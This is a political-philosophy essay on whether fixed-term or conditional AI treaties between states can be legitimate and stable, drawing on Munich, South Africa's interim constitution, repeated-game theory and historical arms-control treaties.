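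The government's signature still gives A a promise to rely on, and it would be strange and dangerous if either side could ignore an AI treaty because B's rulers had no mandate. But if Buchanan and Keohane are right, the signature gives B's people no reason to regard the cap as having authority over them. The poll adds little, since the critical theory principle discounts acceptance that B's own coercive power produced. The amount of protest is no better a guide. Fumagalli cites the realist Nat Rutherford's suggestion that one can judge whether an arrangement is acceptable by how much dissent it provokes, but a police state would do well on that measure because it suppresses dissent.

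It seems better to ask whether people in B have reasons to accept the cap that do not depend on the broadcasts. They may well have such reasons, since an AI system that nobody could control would threaten a farmer in B as much as a farmer in A, and scientists elsewhere can check whether the danger is real. But someone else is then judging for the farmer what he has reason to accept. This is less worrying when the reason is physical safety, which nearly everyone cares about, than when it is something like national destiny.

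Even if the cap passes this test, the way B enforces it might not. If officials took chips only from companies owned by the government's critics, the danger of AI would not justify singling those companies out. Renewal, which counted in favour of the fixed-term pact, also matters much less in B. Every five years A's voters can press their government about the pact, while B's people only get another month of news broadcasts about it.

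### Munich and rotten compromises

On 29 September 1938 Hitler and the leaders of Britain, France and Italy met in Munich and agreed that Germany would take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia with a largely German population. Czechoslovak representatives came to the city, but the four powers did not let them take part or present their case. The foreign minister, Kamil Krofta, told the British, French and Italian envoys that his government submitted to an agreement made "without Czechoslovakia and against her", according to a German telegram in the Avalon Project, an online archive. The prime minister, General Syrový, said in a broadcast that a superior force had compelled the country to accept, according to *Decision to Save Nation*, a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past. In March 1939 the German army seized the whole country.

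Munich is a clear case against the first reading. If the consent of the parties were enough, the agreement would have been legitimate when they signed it, since all four signatories accepted it. Margalit adds that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, never claimed to have been coerced, and that the agreement was therefore a real compromise for Britain. Czechoslovakia was the state that was coerced, and Margalit calls it a victim of the agreement, not a party to it.

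In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk about his book of the same name, Margalit (2009) defined a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. He held that such compromises must be avoided "come what may", though his earlier lectures allowed an exception for preventing much worse cruelty and humiliation. He thought Munich was rotten mainly because of who signed it. If Walther Rathenau, a statesman of Germany's democratic Weimar Republic, had asked for the same land in the name of self-determination, his argument might have been flawed, but it would have been a moral argument and not a rotten one.

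Margalit considered the Munich agreement rotten because dealing with Hitler at all was a moral failure. He regarded trusting a serial betrayer as a separate error of political judgment. On this view, the agreement would have been just as rotten if Hitler had kept his word for twenty years.

Margalit's position is less strict than his slogan, so it may not rule out AI pacts with very cruel governments. According to a review in Commonweal, he considers compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than compromise with Hitler's. Asked in 2009 about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, he said a deal might be permissible if the weapons amounted to coercion, and that he had no general recipe. An AI pact also need not help such a regime maintain its cruelty. Capping the size of its AI systems, for example, would not help it do so in the way that selling it chips for its secret police would.

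But Margalit's explanation is incomplete, because even if Rathenau had been the one asking, the four powers would still have given away Czechoslovak land without hearing from Czechoslovakia. When an audience member raised nearly this point in 2009, Margalit agreed that most rotten compromises come at the expense of a third party, but he did not make the third party's exclusion part of his definition. Munich therefore seems to have involved two wrongs, and an AI pact could repeat the one that does not depend on Hitler. A limit on C's computing is a trivial loss compared with the Sudetenland, and Margalit would probably call it shabby at worst, his word for compromises that are bad but sometimes worth making. Still, the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *30 September 1938* (2024) describes Munich as a decision "about us, without us", and C could say the same about the chip rule.

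### Whether a short term helps outsiders

The simplest argument for a short term is that it imposes less. Margalit's lectures discuss a much graver case of a temporary burden. The United States Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808, about twenty years after the framers wrote it. James Madison said that twenty years would produce "all the mischief" that could be feared, but he defended the clause because the previous arrangement had allowed the trade forever. Margalit thought that people may have to wait for relief from an injustice, but not for longer than a generation, because nobody may sacrifice one generation's lives to give the next a better future. The clause was at the limit of that standard, and in 2009 he still compared the Constitution's recognition of slavery to a cockroach in the soup. Five years of restricted computing, without cruelty, is well within the limit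 of a generation.

The 1808 date also shows how an end date can make an agreement look better than it is. The date concerned the import of slaves and did not free anyone already enslaved. C's disadvantage, though far smaller, would also outlast the pact. Its best engineers might have moved to A by then, and its companies would have missed five years of practice.

The opposing argument is that outsiders may be harmed for a benefit that doesn't last. History Today's *Munich Agreement is Signed* (1998) quotes the Czechoslovak diplomat Jan Masaryk, who told the British that if they had sacrificed his nation to preserve the peace of the world, he would be the first to applaud. Czechoslovakia gave up its border defences for good, but war in Europe began eleven months later. Margalit thinks people should sometimes put up with injustice for the sake of peace, but he means permanent peace and explicitly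 excludes truces, so A and B can't use his argument to defend a five-year pact.

Which argument is right depends on whether the burdens and benefits last for the same period. If the cap makes C safer in each year that it restricts C, ending it early removes both the restriction and the benefit, so a short term does impose less. But if C has to give up something it can't get back, such as a half-built chip factory, every year cut from the pact makes the bargain worse for C. A and B would then owe C compensation as well as an explanation. They might pay for the factory, share their safety research, or guarantee C a supply of chips once the limit ends.

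The four versions of the pact also differ for C in ways that A and B may not notice. The fixed-term pact gives C a date to plan around. Under the conditional pact, a council on which C has no seat decides the date. Under the expected-exit pact, the limit lasts until B finds it convenient to leave. Under the secret-exit pact, C can't know that it should ask for compensation in case the pact ends early.

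The fixed-term pact has its own danger for C, because A and B can renew it. They could extend a five-year limit three times, each time truthfully telling C that it was only for another five years. C would then have lived under the limit for twenty years, with no more say in the last extension than in the original pact. If A and B want to justify the limit to C by its short term, they should either cap the total length or give C a say in whether to renew.

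## How much stability a legitimate order needs

A five-year limit that A and B keep renewing could outlast many constitutions, and plenty of constitutions that were meant to be permanent have failed within a few years. The term written into an arrangement is therefore a poor guide to how stable it is. Still, many people think that a legitimate order has to be stable in some sense, and they could mean at least four different things:

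1. A legitimate order must be permanent, or at least must not plan its own end.
2. A legitimate order must secure peace and safety now.
3. A legitimate order must be likely to last long enough for people to rely on it.
4. An order that has lasted is probably legitimate, because people would otherwise have got rid of it.

The claim about evidence could be true even if the other three were false, just as a full restaurant is a sign of good food even though food can be good without customers.

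History supplies cases of every combination of legitimacy and duration.

| | Short-lived | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Largely legitimate | South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, in force from April 1994 to February 1997. An order can plan its own replacement and still have authority. | The Korean armistice, in force since July 1953. A provisional arrangement can outlast most permanent ones. |
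| Illegitimate | The Soviet emergency committee, 19 to 21 August 1991. A promise to hold power only briefly does not supply authority. | The Assad family's rule in Syria, November 1970 to December 2024. Fear can keep a regime in place for half a century. |

The armistice is the hardest of the four to place. The armies that signed it supported it, but South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, refused to sign, and North Koreans have never been free to object to it. It belongs in the top row mainly because its scope is so narrow. It stops a war that had killed millions of people, without prescribing how anyone should live.

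### Permanence

The best argument for permanence is that authority is useful because it settles things. If a rule has an expiry date, people who dislike it may spend the term preparing for the next fight instead of adapting. Horton (2018), in *Political legitimacy and modus vivendi*, seems to lend this some support when he says that a modus vivendi about a society's basic institutions is best understood as an "ongoing commitment", unlike the short-term settlement of a particular dispute. The AI pact looks more like the latter.

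However, Horton is defining his subject there, constitutions and regimes, and he admits that the line is vague. In the same essay he describes basic political institutions as always in a sense "provisional", because people negotiate them and can reopen them.

South Africa's interim constitution was provisional in a much stronger sense. The African National Congress wanted an elected assembly to write the country's constitution. The governing National Party, which expected to lose the election, wanted guarantees first. So unelected negotiators first agreed on a temporary constitution, which the apartheid-era parliament passed in December 1993. This constitution gave the newly elected parliament, sitting as a constitutional assembly, two years to adopt a final text by a two-thirds majority. The final text also had to comply with 34 principles agreed in advance, and the new Constitutional Court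 would check that it did. The court rejected the first version in September 1996 and approved an amended one that December.

People could accept the interim constitution largely because it was meant to be temporary. South Africans would have had much less reason to accept a permanent constitution from the same negotiators, because most of them had never been allowed to vote for a national government. Even so, not everyone accepted the interim one. The Inkatha Freedom Party joined the 1994 election only about a week before the vote and later walked out of the constitutional assembly.

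The interim constitution may have drawn some of its authority from the permanent one it was meant to produce, since few people would have accepted two years of rules followed by nothing. But the Korean armistice shows that an arrangement can do without the permanent successor it was meant to have. Under its terms, it stays in effect until the two sides replace it, for instance with a peace settlement, and it recommended a political conference within three months. The conference met in Geneva in 1954 and failed to agree on Korea, but the soldiers along the border still have the same reason to hold their fire.

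### Order in the present

A legitimate order must plausibly secure peace and safety now, since a government that can't protect anyone in a city has little basis for telling its residents what to do.

Ferrara (2018), in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, objects to starting with order. He follows John Locke, who thought that an unjust political order could be worse than no order. On this view, the first question about a government is whether it has protected people from oppression, which includes being forced to live by principles they can't endorse as well as being killed. Ferrara is right that order is not enough, but treating order as necessary doesn't imply that it is enough. Williams also required a justification that the people under a power can accept, so he and Ferrara disagree about how much that requirement covers.

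A government in exile is a better counterexample. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, the Dutch government fled to London, and once the army had surrendered, the ministers couldn't police Amsterdam. Many Dutch people still had good reason to regard it as their government, but mainly they had reason to accept its claim to return and its leadership of the resistance to the occupation. It would have been odd for the ministers to insist on their authority over parking in Amsterdam. So a power can keep its right to rule without securing order, but its everyday rules lose much of their purpose.

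An order can be secure even if violence continues. About 14,000 South Africans died in political violence between 1990 and the election of April 1994, and the killing didn't end when the interim constitution took effect. Horton points out that peace and security come in degrees, that people disagree about how much is enough, and that more peace and security is not always better than more of something else. Fumagalli suggests that a settlement should be stable enough to deliver peace relative to the violence people would face without it. South Africa met that standard in 1994, though it would have failed one that required violence to stop.

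### An order that is about to fail

Someone who agrees that permanence is too much to ask can still argue that legitimacy itself requires some stability. Williams's first political question is about how to secure trust and the conditions of cooperation as well as order, and trust and cooperation depend largely on expectations about the future. A nurse who lends a colleague fifty pounds until payday is relying on payday coming. A baker who takes on an apprentice is relying on conditions staying stable for the next three years. If everyone knows that the police and the courts will be gone on Friday, the streets may be quiet on Monday, but the baker will not hire and the nurse will not lend. On this view, an order about to fail secures nothing and so has not answered the first question, because being able to count on tomorrow is part of having secured something today.

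A critic can extend this objection to every temporary order, because each has a last week in which it is in the position just described. On this view, the order stops being legitimate some time before it ends. Even before that point, people who foresee it will stop relying on the order and may start breaking its rules.

The objection is right about trust, so an order must last some minimum time, but how long depends on the task. The baker needs it to last about three years, and the nurse needs it until payday. If two armies agree to stop shooting for 48 hours to collect their wounded, the truce has secured everything it promised once it has held for those 48 hours. The objection shows that an order can be too short-lived, but it would rule out temporary orders only if every task needed an indefinite future.

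Whether an order's last week is a problem depends on what will replace it. In January 1997 South Africa's constitution had only days left, but people had no special reason to stop lending money or hiring apprentices, because the courts and nearly all existing laws were going to continue under the new constitution. People need to be able to rely on legal protection, which can continue after the document that provides it expires. If nothing is going to replace an order, its last week is a problem, and the people who run it can't fix that by pointing out that they always said it would end.

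### What sets the minimum

Fumagalli's comparison with the violence people would otherwise face is part of the answer, but it is too weak a test on its own. An agreement that keeps the peace for one afternoon is better than fighting that afternoon, but it is still a terrible agreement if it requires one side to give up its weapons permanently.

As with State C's half-built chip factory, the sacrifice lasts longer than the benefit. This suggests that a legitimate order must last at least about as long as people need to recover what it asks them to give up. Suppose that obeying takes a household 300 hours of work at the start, and that the protection is worth 100 hours of work a year to it. If nothing else matters, the order has to last three years. If the government compensates the household for half of the initial work, eighteen months is enough.

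By this measure, the risk of collapse can matter more than a planned end date. A regime with no end date but a fifty percent chance of collapsing each year lasts about two years on average, which is too short for the household, while a five-year pact that nobody expects to fail early is long enough.

The calculation leaves a lot out. A soldier who dies for a country gets nothing back, so if his sacrifice is justified, it must be because of what it does for other people. The calculation also works for only one household at a time, and an order can give its subjects much more than it takes from them on average while some of them lose everything.

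People also differ in what they can bear. Fossen thinks Williams chose the wrong first question, and that people caught up in politics face the more personal question "what can I live with?" On his account, a situation is a modus vivendi for someone if they judge that they can go on living within its terms and pursue their complaints there. It can stop being one for them even while the streets stay peaceful, for instance if their government begins to persecute a minority in their name.

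Fossen says that accepting a settlement at most begins a modus vivendi, because people then have to live with it. Duration therefore matters, but longer isn't always better. Many people who could live with a year of military service couldn't live with thirty, so a short term can make an arrangement tolerable as well as less useful. An order's length thus has a maximum, set by what people can endure, as well as a minimum, set by their need to rely on it. If a harsh order needs a long time to produce its benefits, there may be no acceptable length.

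For the AI pact, when it ends therefore matters less than how much time people can count on before then. The fixed-term pact gives a company five years, if both sides keep to it. Under the conditional pact, the council might find after three months that the danger has passed, just after the company has spent heavily on complying. A rule that the council can't lift the cap in the first two years would solve this. A notice period would help in a similar way in the expected-exit pact. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, so either party could plan on the treaty staying in force for at least that long, unless the other broke it.

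### Balances of power and the reasons people comply

Rawls objected to a modus vivendi because a mere balance of forces lacks "stability for the right reasons", in which citizens support their institutions because they think them just. Two orders could last equally long and differ in this respect, so his objection is not about duration. Realists disagree with Rawls over whether legitimacy needs this kind of support, or only that people have adequate reasons of any kind to accept the order they live under.

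Realists tend to admit that stability is a weakness of their view. In her introduction to *Deep Disagreement and Political Legitimacy* (2018), a Biblioteca della libertà collection of essays on modus vivendi that includes Horton's and Ferrara's, Roberta Sala says that all the contributors recognise that a modus vivendi demands less than a moral consensus but also guarantees less stability.

Ferrara thinks the drawback is greater than that. He shares Rawls's worry about parties that comply only for their own advantage, and he argues that the theory has to rely on a balance of power, so that only agreements between parties of roughly equal strength have much chance of lasting. He also objects that John Gray, a leading defender of modus vivendi, is inconsistent, because Gray puts peace first but then says that universal human values limit what kinds of peace are acceptable. Ferrara compares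 this to a pacifist who makes an exception for self-defence and so becomes a believer in just wars. Without such limits, Ferrara argues, a deal between the Assad regime and Islamic State would count as a modus vivendi in the same sense as the coexistence of different ways of life in France.

The complaint about consistency is a good objection to Gray. It is weaker against Horton, who excludes arrangements that rest on serious direct threats because he thinks they are tyranny rather than a way of living together. But Horton admits that it is often unclear what counts as a threat, and he would need some standard for deciding those cases.

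Ferrara suggests that some citizens can endorse an order's institutions as just while others go along with them out of prudence. He thinks authority comes close to arbitrary power only where everyone's support is purely prudential. He is writing about constitutions, but a treaty could have mixed support too. If A's government supported the cap on principle and B's merely found it convenient, the main risk would be a shift in B's interests.

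*Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) challenges the assumption that self-interest makes agreements fragile. In effect, Basu asks why the side that loses an election accepts the result. She draws on formal models of democracy in which citizens care only about their own long-term advantage and four conditions keep the system going: the rules limit what the government may do, each citizen expects to do better under the system than without it, citizens defend other people's rights as well as their own, and each expects the others to do the same.

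Even a selfish citizen has a reason to meet the third condition. If she stands by while the government silences her opponents, they will not help her when it tries to silence her. A politician who tries to cancel an election therefore faces resistance even from some of his own supporters, whichever party is in office. The bargain survives changes of power because it is an agreement about how power changes hands.

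This is a serious reply to Rawls, though it is partly true by definition. Basu describes what a self-enforcing democracy would be like and shows that shifts in power between its parties would not destroy it. Whether any particular modus vivendi meets her conditions is a separate question, and she accepts that a shock can break the system if enough citizens stop expecting to gain from it.

Her argument also doesn't directly apply to A and B, because she explicitly rejects Rawls's comparison between a modus vivendi and a treaty. Democratic citizens create a government that can punish cheats, and their agreement regulates the power they compete for. A treaty creates no such government, and B gains strength through work in laboratories that the treaty may not cover. The treaty also has only two parties, so if one cheats, there are no other members to stop it. Other states could help to some extent,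 for example by refusing to trade with whichever side broke the cap, but they would have to organise this themselves.

The Korean armistice is better evidence about treaties, because it has survived large shifts in power without a common government. In the 1950s North Korea had more heavy industry than the South. South Korea's economy is now dozens of times larger, and North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006. The North has announced more than once that it no longer considers itself bound, and in 2010 it shelled a South Korean island and killed four people, yet full-scale war has not resumed. American troops in the South and the certainty of enormous casualties, rather than a shared sense of justice, have kept war unattractive to both sides despite these shifts. So a balance of forces can last for generations if whoever breaks it would suffer badly enough, but a country that left an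 AI pact would probably suffer much less.

Muro Cabral (2023), in *Political realism, modus vivendi and agonistic democracy*, suggests another source of stability that doesn't require shared principles. He argues that theorists of modus vivendi have said too little about the procedures that would keep disagreements from turning into conflicts. He looks for them in agonistic democracy, a family of theories on which political conflict is permanent and needs an outlet. Such procedures can also help stabilize a short-lived order. South Africa's interim constitution lasted under three years, but it had a court to decide whether the final text broke the bargain. When the court ruled that the first version did, the assembly rewrote it. A
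 short-lived arrangement can therefore still recover from a shock, which is part of stability.

### What a long life is evidence of

Horton's account of acceptance offers the best case for treating the fact that an order has lasted a long time as evidence of its legitimacy. He looks at what people do as well as what they say. If they take part in normal politics, use the courts and enjoy the benefits of an order, they appear to accept its authority, even if they have private reservations. An order that has lasted for decades has a long record of such behaviour. By this test, B could be a full party to the expected-exit pact while openly expecting to leave, as long as it admits the inspectors and takes its complaints to the joint council in the meantime.

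Fossen notices a problem with tying legitimacy to acceptance in this way. Horton wrote in 2010 that a modus vivendi exists only so long as the parties continue to accept it. If so, anyone who denies that one exists can make the denial true by withdrawing. But people who withdraw often say that the authorities had already wrecked the arrangement, and they could be right or wrong about that. Fossen traces the problem to Horton's switching between what people accept and what is acceptable. If acceptability is what counts, an order can lose its legitimacy while everyone still complies with it, so its survival is only fallible evidence of legitimacy.

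Outward compliance misled many observers of Syria. Hafez al-Assad took power in 1970, and his son Bashar succeeded him in 2000. Syrians went to work, used the courts and voted in staged referendums, which matched much of the behaviour on Horton's list. They also knew that the army had killed thousands of people in Hama in 1982. The state of emergency that gave the security services much of their power was officially temporary, but it lasted from 1963, before the Assads took over, until 2011. When rebels launched an offensive in November 2024, the regime fell in less than two weeks because very few of its soldiers were willing to fight for it.

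A short life can be equally misleading. Nobody thinks the Dutch government lacked authority because its army held out for only five days. But the collapse of the Soviet emergency committee in 1991 is good evidence that it lacked authority, because the people it claimed to command refused its orders. The plotters confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home on 18 August, and the next day the committee, made up of eight senior officials, announced a six-month state of emergency in parts of the country. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament building, the troops did not attack it, and by 21 August the attempt was over.

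An order's survival is therefore strong evidence that people accept it only if they could easily have refused to obey. Obedience is weak evidence of acceptance when refusing would have meant prison. Likewise, if B keeps to the AI pact's cap in the second year because it doesn't yet have enough chips to exceed it, A learns almost nothing about whether B accepts the limit. A learns a good deal more if B has the chips in the fourth year and still keeps to the cap.

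## Whether a known end date makes the parties defect early

Suppose B does have enough chips to exceed the cap in the fourth year of the fixed-term pact. One of its officials might point out that the pact ends next year, so B has little to lose by starting a bigger training run now. Officials in A can foresee this and might start their own in year three. Game theorists can extend this reasoning to prove that, under certain assumptions, both sides will race from the first day. If the proof applied to real pacts, there would be no working agreement left to call legitimate. A's government would also be misleading the AI company when it says that competitors in B are keeping to the same limit.

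### Counting back from the last year

Suppose A and B each get 3 points a year if both keep to the cap and 1 point a year if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

| | B keeps to the cap | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Each party does better that year by racing, whatever the other does. A party that races gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the cap, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Yet both would rather keep the cap and get 3 each than race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a repeated game when the same players face it repeatedly. They call breaking the cap "defecting".

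Backward induction means solving such a game from the end. In year five, neither state can be punished later, so both race. In year four, both know they will race in year five whatever happens, so holding back would earn them nothing later, and they race in year four too. The same reasoning applies to years three, two and one. Each state gets 5 points over the five years instead of 15. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the general result that when both players know which round is last, always defecting is the only equilibrium in which every threat is credible.

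If this argument were right, a fifty-year pact would unravel as quickly as a shorter one. That is some reason to doubt it, since hardly anyone expects governments to break a fifty-year treaty in its first week because of what will happen in its last week.

The proof assumes that A and B both know which year is the last, that each is sure the other cares only about these payoffs and will reason in the same way, and that nothing they do during the pact can affect how they treat each other afterwards. The argument is a bigger problem for the honest versions of the pact than for the dishonest one. In the secret-exit pact, A doesn't know of any last year, so it can't reason backward from one.

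Early defection also depends on racing alone being attractive. If A's leaders think that a state racing alone might lose control of its own AI, they may value that outcome at 2 points instead of 5. A state with those values that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too, even in the last year, so there is no final defection to preempt by defecting earlier. The objection is therefore weaker when both governments fear the technology than when they signed mainly because they feared each other.

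### An uncertain end

Suppose instead that nobody knows when the pact will end. Each year it has a chance *p* of continuing for another year. Each state threatens to race permanently if the other breaks the cap even once.

A state that breaks the cap this year gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. From then on it gets 1 instead of 3 in every year that the pact would otherwise have lasted, so it loses 2 in each of those years. (Once the pact is over, both states race in any case, so those years cancel out.) The expected number of further years is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). If we ignore the fact that people care less about later years, restraint pays when

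2 × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2, which means *p* ≥ ½.

If the pact's chance of continuing each year is exactly one half, it lasts two years on average, counting the current one. So restraint can be rational in a pact that everyone expects to end in about two years, while backward induction implies that parties to a pact with a fixed term of fifty years will defect from the start. Pacts unravel because everyone can identify the last year in advance, not because their expected life is short.

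The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. If a year of racing alone were worth 21 points, perhaps because a small lead in AI lets a state build a bigger one, the chance of continuing would have to be at least nine in ten, so the pact would have to last at least ten years on average. Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if A expects B to race from the start, A should race too, however likely the pact is to continue.

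An uncertain end date prevents early defection only if there is no latest possible date. If the pact might end in any year but must be over by year ten, both states will race in year ten, so neither has a reason to hold back in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Limiting the pact's total length to protect State C creates this problem, because it gives A and B a known last year. Giving C a say in each renewal would protect it without setting a last year.

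The conditional pact's end date is uncertain at first, but the parties may learn it in advance. If the expert council announces in March that it expects to lift the cap in December, A and B again have a known end date. That is less worrying if the council is right that the danger has fallen.

### Rewards at the end and doubts about the other side

A tenant who is moving out in June still has a reason to pay May's rent if she wants a reference from her landlord. In *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed that players who know when a game will end can still cooperate if it has more than one equilibrium, because they can reward good behaviour with a better ending.

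Suppose A and B will meet after year five to negotiate what comes next. If the talks go well, they will adopt common rules for testing AI systems, which are worth 6 points to each state. If the talks go badly, each gets 2. Both states know that the talks will go well only if neither has broken the cap. A state that breaks the cap in year five now gains 2 points and loses 4, so both keep to it. A state that breaks it in any earlier year loses even more.

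This works only if both states want to keep to the testing rules once they have them, without any further threat. If the follow-up agreement were another five-year cap with the same payoffs, the reasoning that leads to early defection would start from the end of that agreement instead.

There is also a problem with the threat. If B breaks the cap and then apologises, A would hurt itself by ruining the talks, so it may well let the matter drop. The parties can avoid this if there are several workable successor agreements, some better for A and some better for B. The state that broke the cap then gets the less favourable one, and the injured state has no reason to forgive. (This assumes that the injured state is still strong enough to insist.)

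*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) drops the assumption that each player knows exactly what the other is like. Suppose A thinks B's government might be the type that keeps its promises as long as others do. A then has a reason to keep to the cap in the early years and find out. A more calculating government in B has a reason to act like the promise-keeping type, because A will keep to the cap as long as it isn't sure which type B is. Both may therefore comply until near the end, though neither is especially honest.

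A small amount of doubt can be enough. Suppose a pact lasts five years. If B would match A's restraint, A gets 9 points by racing throughout and 15 by holding back until B races. If B always races, A gets 5 points by racing throughout and 4 by holding back until B races. Holding back is therefore the better plan if A thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that B will match it. The threshold is one in three for a three-year pact and one in seventeen for a ten-year pact. A longer fixed term helps in this model because A risks one bad year for more good ones. The last year remains a problem, though, because A would do better still in the five-year pact by holding back for four years and racing in the fifth.

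### Laboratory experiments

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested whether a known ending matters apart from the length of the game. He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for small amounts of money against anonymous partners. Half of the sessions used games of exactly one, two or four rounds. In the other half, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was zero, one half or three quarters, which gave these games the same expected lengths as the fixed ones. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the four-round games, excluding each student's first three games in each condition.

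| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, after four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

In the last round of the fixed game, students cooperated about as rarely as those who played only once. They seem to have anticipated this, since they cooperated less from the first round. So the objection is partly right, since a known end date does reduce cooperation early on. But a third of the students still cooperated in the first round, when backward induction predicts that none would.

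The threshold for uncertain endings also mattered. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. When the chance of another round was one half, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium under one set but not under the other. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds where it wasn't an equilibrium and in 19 percent where it was, which is still rather low. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave each player between 23 and 77 games to learn from. Cooperation declined with experience when it could not be an equilibrium, but even experienced players often failed to achieve it when it could.

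Cooperation in Dal Bó's fixed four-round games fell from 32 percent in the first game to 21 percent in the tenth, perhaps because people slowly work out backward induction. Embrey and colleagues looked into this with students at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games each and changed partners after every game. They knew how many rounds each game would have, either four or eight. In the "easy" version, a player gained little by defecting and lost little if the other player did, and in the "hard" version, both amounts were larger.

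The second column of the next table shows how likely a player must be to meet a cooperative partner for cooperation to be worth trying, calculated in the same way as the one-in-seven figure for the pact. The other columns show cooperation rates from the sixteenth game onwards.

| Game | Chance needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, four rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
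| Hard, eight rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made the two middle games equally promising, and first-round cooperation in them did not differ significantly. This suggests that longer games start with more cooperation mainly because players have more to gain from it, not because they find it hard to reason eight steps back from the end. The five-year pact, with its threshold of 14 percent, most resembles the game in the bottom row, in which nearly everyone cooperated at first and almost nobody did at the end.

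Cooperation did unravel in that game, but slowly. Players learned to cooperate until some round and then stop, and the most common stopping point moved about one round earlier for every ten games they played. States don't get that kind of practice, since they might sign a treaty like this once in a generation.

On the other hand, governments can employ people who already know the theory. They also decide in groups, and in an experiment by Kagel and McGee that Embrey and colleagues describe, teams of two defected earlier than individuals. Mao and colleagues found more lasting cooperation among 94 people who played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier during the first week, but this mostly stopped afterward, and about 40 percent of the players never defected first even though holding back cost them money.

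How quickly the parties can respond to each other also matters. Embrey and colleagues report that Friedman and Oprea found far more cooperation when players could respond almost at once. If A can discover a breach through inspections and answer it within three months, B gets 5 points a year instead of 3 for only a quarter of a year, a gain of half a point. In theory the countdown still applies, with quarters in place of years, but B would be risking a good arrangement for very little. Good inspections therefore provide much of the protection against early defection that an uncertain end date would.

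In all of these experiments, people played for a few dollars and had no voters, generals or allies to answer to. The results are good evidence that backward induction predicts poorly how people start a game with a known end, but fairly well how they finish it. We can't infer from them how many months before an AI pact expires the parties would start to defect.

### Why governments choose short terms

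Even if a long or open-ended pact is easier to enforce, governments may not always prefer one. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). The longer an agreement will last, the more it matters who gets the better terms, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

Suppose A and B are choosing between two versions of the cap. One is worth 3.5 points a year to A and 2.5 to B, and the other is the reverse. Getting its preferred version is worth an extra 2 points to either side over two years, and 20 over twenty. Each side loses roughly 2 points for every year without an agreement, because they race in the meantime. So neither gains by holding out for a year over a two-year pact, but either might hold out for several years over a twenty-year one. AI changes so quickly that several years of haggling could be worse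 than an imperfect pact both can sign now.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. She found that governments are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are less certain how its future benefits will be divided. On her account, a fixed term works as a trial period, after which governments can renegotiate using what they have learned. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

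Governments would hardly keep signing fixed-term agreements if they all collapsed right away. But many such agreements, such as loans or air-traffic arrangements, give the parties little reason to cheat, so arms treaties are a harder test.

### What states did as arms treaties ran out

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Under Article XXIII it would run until 31 December 1936, and beyond that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date it could. (Finke mistakenly places the notice after 24 years, when it came after not quite thirteen.)

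There was some cheating, and several Japanese cruisers were heavier than the treaty allowed. But the end date mainly led navies to prepare for the treaty's expiry. Japan began designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted weight, in 1934 but didn't start building it until November 1937. Britain ordered the battleship *King George V* in July 1936 and began construction on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty expired.

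Finke expects AI developers to do the same. If they are confident that a limit won't be renewed, they can spend its last months preparing for a surge, for instance by buying chips and collecting data. A and B could extend the pact to cover such preparations, but that would make it harder to enforce. Preparation is also a bigger worry in AI than it was with battleships, because those took years to build.

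The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* draws a harsher lesson from the naval treaty and advises the United States to talk to China about AI without signing anything. It argues that Japan's exit left the other navies organised around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The treaty did shape their fleets, but Japan gained no lasting lead in battleships. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States commissioned ten new ones and Japan two. Two years' notice gave the Americans time to respond, and they had far more industry than Japan. A state that lost its lead in AI might have neither the time nor the greater industrial capacity to respond.

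R Street's other example counts against blaming end dates for defection. The Soviet Union secretly began a huge biological weapons programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty has no end date, but it lacked a way to catch cheats.

The United States and the Soviet Union also signed the interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years, until October 1977. A few days before it expired, with a successor still under negotiation, each government announced that it would keep respecting the limits if the other did. SALT II, signed in 1979, never entered into force, but both sides broadly kept to its limits until President Reagan abandoned the arrangement in 1986. The five-year freeze had led to about fourteen years of restraint,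 but it did not stop either side from putting more warheads on each missile, and both did so.

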